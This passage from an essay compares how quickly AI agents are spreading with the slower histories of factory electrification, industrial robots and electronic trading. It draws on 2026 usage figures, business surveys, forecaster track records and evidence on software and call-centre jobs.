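Researchers later found that scoring doesn't explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and compared them by pretraining loss. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. That value was about the same whatever the model's size, and the pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scores. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that extra training on a task makes improvement begin in weaker models.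 In some cases, this let them predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Some of the jumps came from the scoring, and others were real but followed a gradual improvement in prediction. Neither kind is good evidence of a break on its own. But abilities are hard to foresee even when loss falls smoothly. When OpenAI published its record, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz).

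Loss has also become a less complete guide to capability since those studies. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, made models much more capable but hardly changed their loss. A forecaster in 2023 who knew the exact loss of every OpenAI model for the next two and a half years would have seen an almost flat line and might reasonably have expected little progress.

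## How fast agents spread compared with earlier automation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. Their main example is the electric motor, which took about four decades to transform American factories. Agents are reaching users far faster than that, but many people at a company can use agents without the company changing how it works.

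### The electric motor in factories

In *Computer And Dynamo*, David compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, because economists were puzzled that rapid innovation had raised measured productivity so little. Electricity had also started slowly. In 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! article on David's work.

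Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the change inside factories. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to them. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. They then changed the system in three steps:

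1. **Line shaft drive.** A large motor replaced the steam engine, and the shafts and belts stayed. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms.
2. **Group drive.** From the 1890s, several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a factory could switch off any group it wasn't using.
3. **Unit drive.** Each machine got its own motor. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and move materials by crane.

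Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 per cent of the total. Rearranging the work was worth far more. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to electrify, so their results may be better than average.

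Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. It didn't pay to scrap them, so owners often added motors to their existing equipment. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914.

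Unit drive was also expensive to install. A motor that drives a group of machines only has to handle their average load, since they rarely all work hard at once. Separate motors must each handle their own machine's maximum load, and Devine reports that their total capacity was often five to seven times that of a group motor.

Manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. David and Wright attribute this only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and factory wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to make better use of their workers.

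Factory electrification supports the claim that organisations must change first, since motors brought small savings in old layouts and large gains in new ones. It gives weaker support for expecting AI to take 40 years, because electrification's pace also depended on the price of electricity, the life of steam plants and the supply of labour, and AI may have no equivalent of these.

### Robots and electronic trading

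Industrial robots spread slowly too. General Motors installed the first one in 1961. By 2023 the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.3 million at work worldwide, or 162 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees.

Electronic trading spread slowly at first, then quickly. The New York Stock Exchange started to route orders electronically in 1976, but in January 2005 it still handled 79 per cent of the trading in its own listed shares, much of it through people on the floor. By October 2009 that figure had fallen to 25 per cent, according to the SEC, and by most estimates high-frequency traders accounted for at least half of all American share trading. Between those dates, the SEC introduced rules that favoured prices a computer could accept immediately. The technology had been ready for years, so this is an example of an institution delaying a change and then allowing it.

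### Users, revenue and business surveys in 2026

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them use a chatbot, which mainly gives answers and leaves the person to act on them. OpenAI's agent products, Codex for software and ChatGPT Work for office tasks, together had more than 35 million weekly users in September, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is only about 3 per cent of the total, though the line between chatbot and agent is unclear because ChatGPT can also take actions such as searching the web.

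The number of agent users has grown very fast. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million in early June. In July OpenAI put Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work alongside a new model. Within days the two products had 8 million users. Many of these people only had to open an app they already used, whereas a factory needed wiring and a power supply before it could run its first motor.

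Growth among businesses looks slower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) puts the figure at 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, and reports that use among firms with fewer than 20 hardly changed over the period.

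Older figures from the same survey aren't comparable. As the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, which would include drafting marketing emails with a chatbot.

Firms that use AI often make limited use of it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57 per cent of firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer. The best figure for agents is probably from a McKinsey survey, in which 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations said their organisations were scaling up agents. The survey is unofficial, and "scaling up" can mean many things.

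The available figures measure different things:

| Technology | Early date | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | First used about 1883 | 78% of the power for driving machines in 1929 |
| Industrial robots | First installed in 1961 | 162 per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023 |
| Electronic trading in American shares | Order routing from 1976 | High-frequency traders in about half or more of trading by 2009 |
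| AI of any kind in American firms | No clear starting date | 17–20% of firms in early 2026 |
| OpenAI's agent products | Under 1 million weekly users in February 2026 | Over 35 million in September 2026 |

The figure for motors is a share of all the power in use, while the figure for AI includes any firm with at least one application. By Devine's figures, motors supplied about a quarter of 1 per cent of factory power in 1889, but a survey that asked owners whether they had any motors would probably have found them in a larger share of factories. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to know the share of a company's work that agents do.

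Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people did 5.7 per cent of work tasks with help from AI at the end of 2025. That figure includes chatbots, so the share that agents did by themselves must have been smaller.

### What forecasters got wrong

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

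AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics by decades. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue, though by less. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

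But most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. So capability and sales exceeded the forecasts, while effects on the wider economy matched them, as Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would suggest. This isn't strong evidence for their view over their critics', because people who expect a sudden transformation a few years from now would also expect little effect on today's statistics.

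Todd's scoring also depends on the choice of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7. They were far off only on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. The forecasters in that survey may have been better informed, or 2025 may have been easier to predict than 2026.

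### Whose skills have lost value

Tushman and Anderson's skills test is easiest to apply to software, where agents have spread furthest. An anonymous tech lead quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten says that the senior engineers at one company no longer write code by hand. The tech lead says some jobs that took a week now take a one-hour meeting to specify and two hours of supervised agent work, and everyone spends more time on review. One person's account can't show how common such changes are, but this one fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of programmers to crane operators.

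If that picture is right, typing out routine code has lost much of its value, while specifying and checking code have become more valuable. Engineers who can do all three have lost less than the makers of mechanical calculators did, because checking code requires knowledge of code. People who were valuable mainly because others couldn't program may have lost more. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20 per cent of Codex's users in June were knowledge workers outside software development, and that some of them were building small tools that used to require an engineer.

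Call centres are a harder case. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such falls in the company's data, which begin in 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT, then stalled or declined while other office jobs continued to grow.

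The workers' skills don't seem to transfer well to better jobs. Among those in middle-income countries who moved to other work, only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money.

The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call-centre industries, is an exception. Its contact centres and business-processing firms added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited in the economist JC Punongbayan's Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion.

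Both sets of figures could be right. Revelio Labs says the decline began in rich countries, so some of the remaining work may have moved to cheaper ones. The Philippine total includes business processing as well as phone calls. Punongbayan points out that a growing industry can still employ fewer people than it would have without AI.

The role of agents in this decline is even less clear. Call-centre employment peaked more than two years before OpenAI's agents had a million users, so the early part of the decline must have had other causes, such as chatbots, simpler automation or weak demand. Employment fell most steeply in the most recent quarter, which would fit a growing effect from agents but doesn't prove one. The head of TaskUs, a support company, has predicted that agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent, though the company sells that service.

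The effect on skills may appear first in hiring. A Straits Times column cites a study in which an AI assistant raised support workers' productivity by 15 per cent, with the largest gains for the least experienced. The assistant only suggested replies, but if agents have a similar effect, experience will still be useful but give veterans less of an advantage. The column also cites an August 2026 Stanford study of American payroll data. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds lagged behind that of their peers, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers don't claim that AI caused this. If it did, people who haven't yet acquired the skill lose the most, and companies will have trouble finding experienced supervisors later.

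So far, this is at most a partial case of competence destruction. Some tasks have lost their value, but few whole trades have. The closest match to the calculator makers may be developers who write step-by-step scripts for office robots, since an agent doesn't need a script, but that is a guess.

### Reach across the economy

A general-purpose technology has to keep improving and be used across industries. Agents clearly meet the first condition. Many industries use them, but only to a limited extent. Your AI Reference reports that 39.7 per cent of American firms in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance use AI, against about 20 per cent overall. Those figures cover every kind of AI, and agents are probably more concentrated in software and office work than AI as a whole.

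The evidence is mixed on the remaining condition, that users invent things themselves. Users of the electric motor came up with new factory layouts, and the motor also suited other people's inventions, such as Ford's moving assembly line. The best example for AI is mathematics. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which is a large gain for research in another field. The tools that office workers build with Codex are a more ordinary example. But there is little sign yet of companies that have invented a new way to organize work around agents and sell something better or much cheaper as a result.

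David and Wright worried that the concept of a general-purpose technology was "getting out of hand" because other economists had applied it to so many technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser. Agents might be one part of a larger general-purpose technology, the language model or the computer, much as the electric motor was one part of electrification.

### Two explanations for the fast start

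One explanation for agents' rapid spread is that they are cheap to try, because the computers, internet connections and more than a billion ChatGPT users were already there. On this view, agents are still at the line shaft drive stage, where one part of the old system has changed and everything around it is the same. Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?* describes 2025 surveys in which most companies' agents were still pilots or experiments. Companies were also paying consultants billions to connect AI to their systems and redesign their processes, which suggests that this work was neither quick nor automatic.

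The warehouse could easily get stuck at that stage. Its reorder point includes a week's reserve of seals. If the agent only takes over the buyer's emails, the firm saves some wages. If the agent also checks several suppliers every day and can switch between them quickly, the firm might safely keep smaller reserves of everything it stocks, including seals, and rent a smaller building. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the possibility, trust the agent enough to act on it, and wait for the lease to end.

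The other explanation is that agents will shorten the reorganisation by doing part of it. An electric motor couldn't redraw a factory's floor plan, but an agent can write the program that connects the stock database to a supplier's system, transfer the old records and draft new instructions for staff. This could remove one of the main causes of delay in David and Wright's history, the too-high cost of replacing a working factory. In an office, much of what has to be replaced is software, and a large part of the cost is programmers' time.

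The best evidence for this explanation is in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, which reports that nearly all of OpenAI's staff had moved from chatbots to agents by June. But all the data came from OpenAI, which is unusual because it sells the product and has thousands of people who know how to use it. Even there, high use doesn't prove that the company reorganised faster.

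Agents also can't carry out a whole reorganisation. Managers, staff and sometimes regulators have to agree on who may spend money, who answers for mistakes and who loses a job, however quickly an agent drafts the plan. In the GitHub study, code grew much faster than releases, which suggests that such limits already matter in software. For now, cheap access explains more of the evidence than faster reorganisation does. The idea that agents speed up reorganisation is most plausible for companies whose work is mainly on computers, and least plausible for those that would have to change buildings and machinery.

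### Measurements that would separate them

User counts can't show which explanation is right, because they would rise quickly under either one. A better measure would be the share of a company's work that agents complete without a person approving each step. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, say that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on the tasks companies delegate to AI.

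Researchers could also measure how long a company takes, after first using agents, to change the work around them, for instance by dropping an approval step, rewriting job descriptions or retiring an old program. If agents help with reorganisation, this delay should be shorter than it was for earlier business software and should shrink as agents improve. The cost of redesigning a process, including consultants' fees, should fall too. If agents are easy to try but don't help with reorganisation, use will go up while the delay and the cost stay about the same.

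The measure of success should be finished output, such as software releases or orders that arrive on time, per hour of work. Drafts and lines of code are poor measures because agents produce them so easily.

Well-run companies may both adopt agents early and reorganise quickly for other reasons, so even with good data, researchers could wrongly credit agents for the reorganisation. A company with many similar branches could avoid this problem by giving agents to a random half of them first. After a year or two, researchers could compare how much each half had changed its way of working and how much its output had grown.
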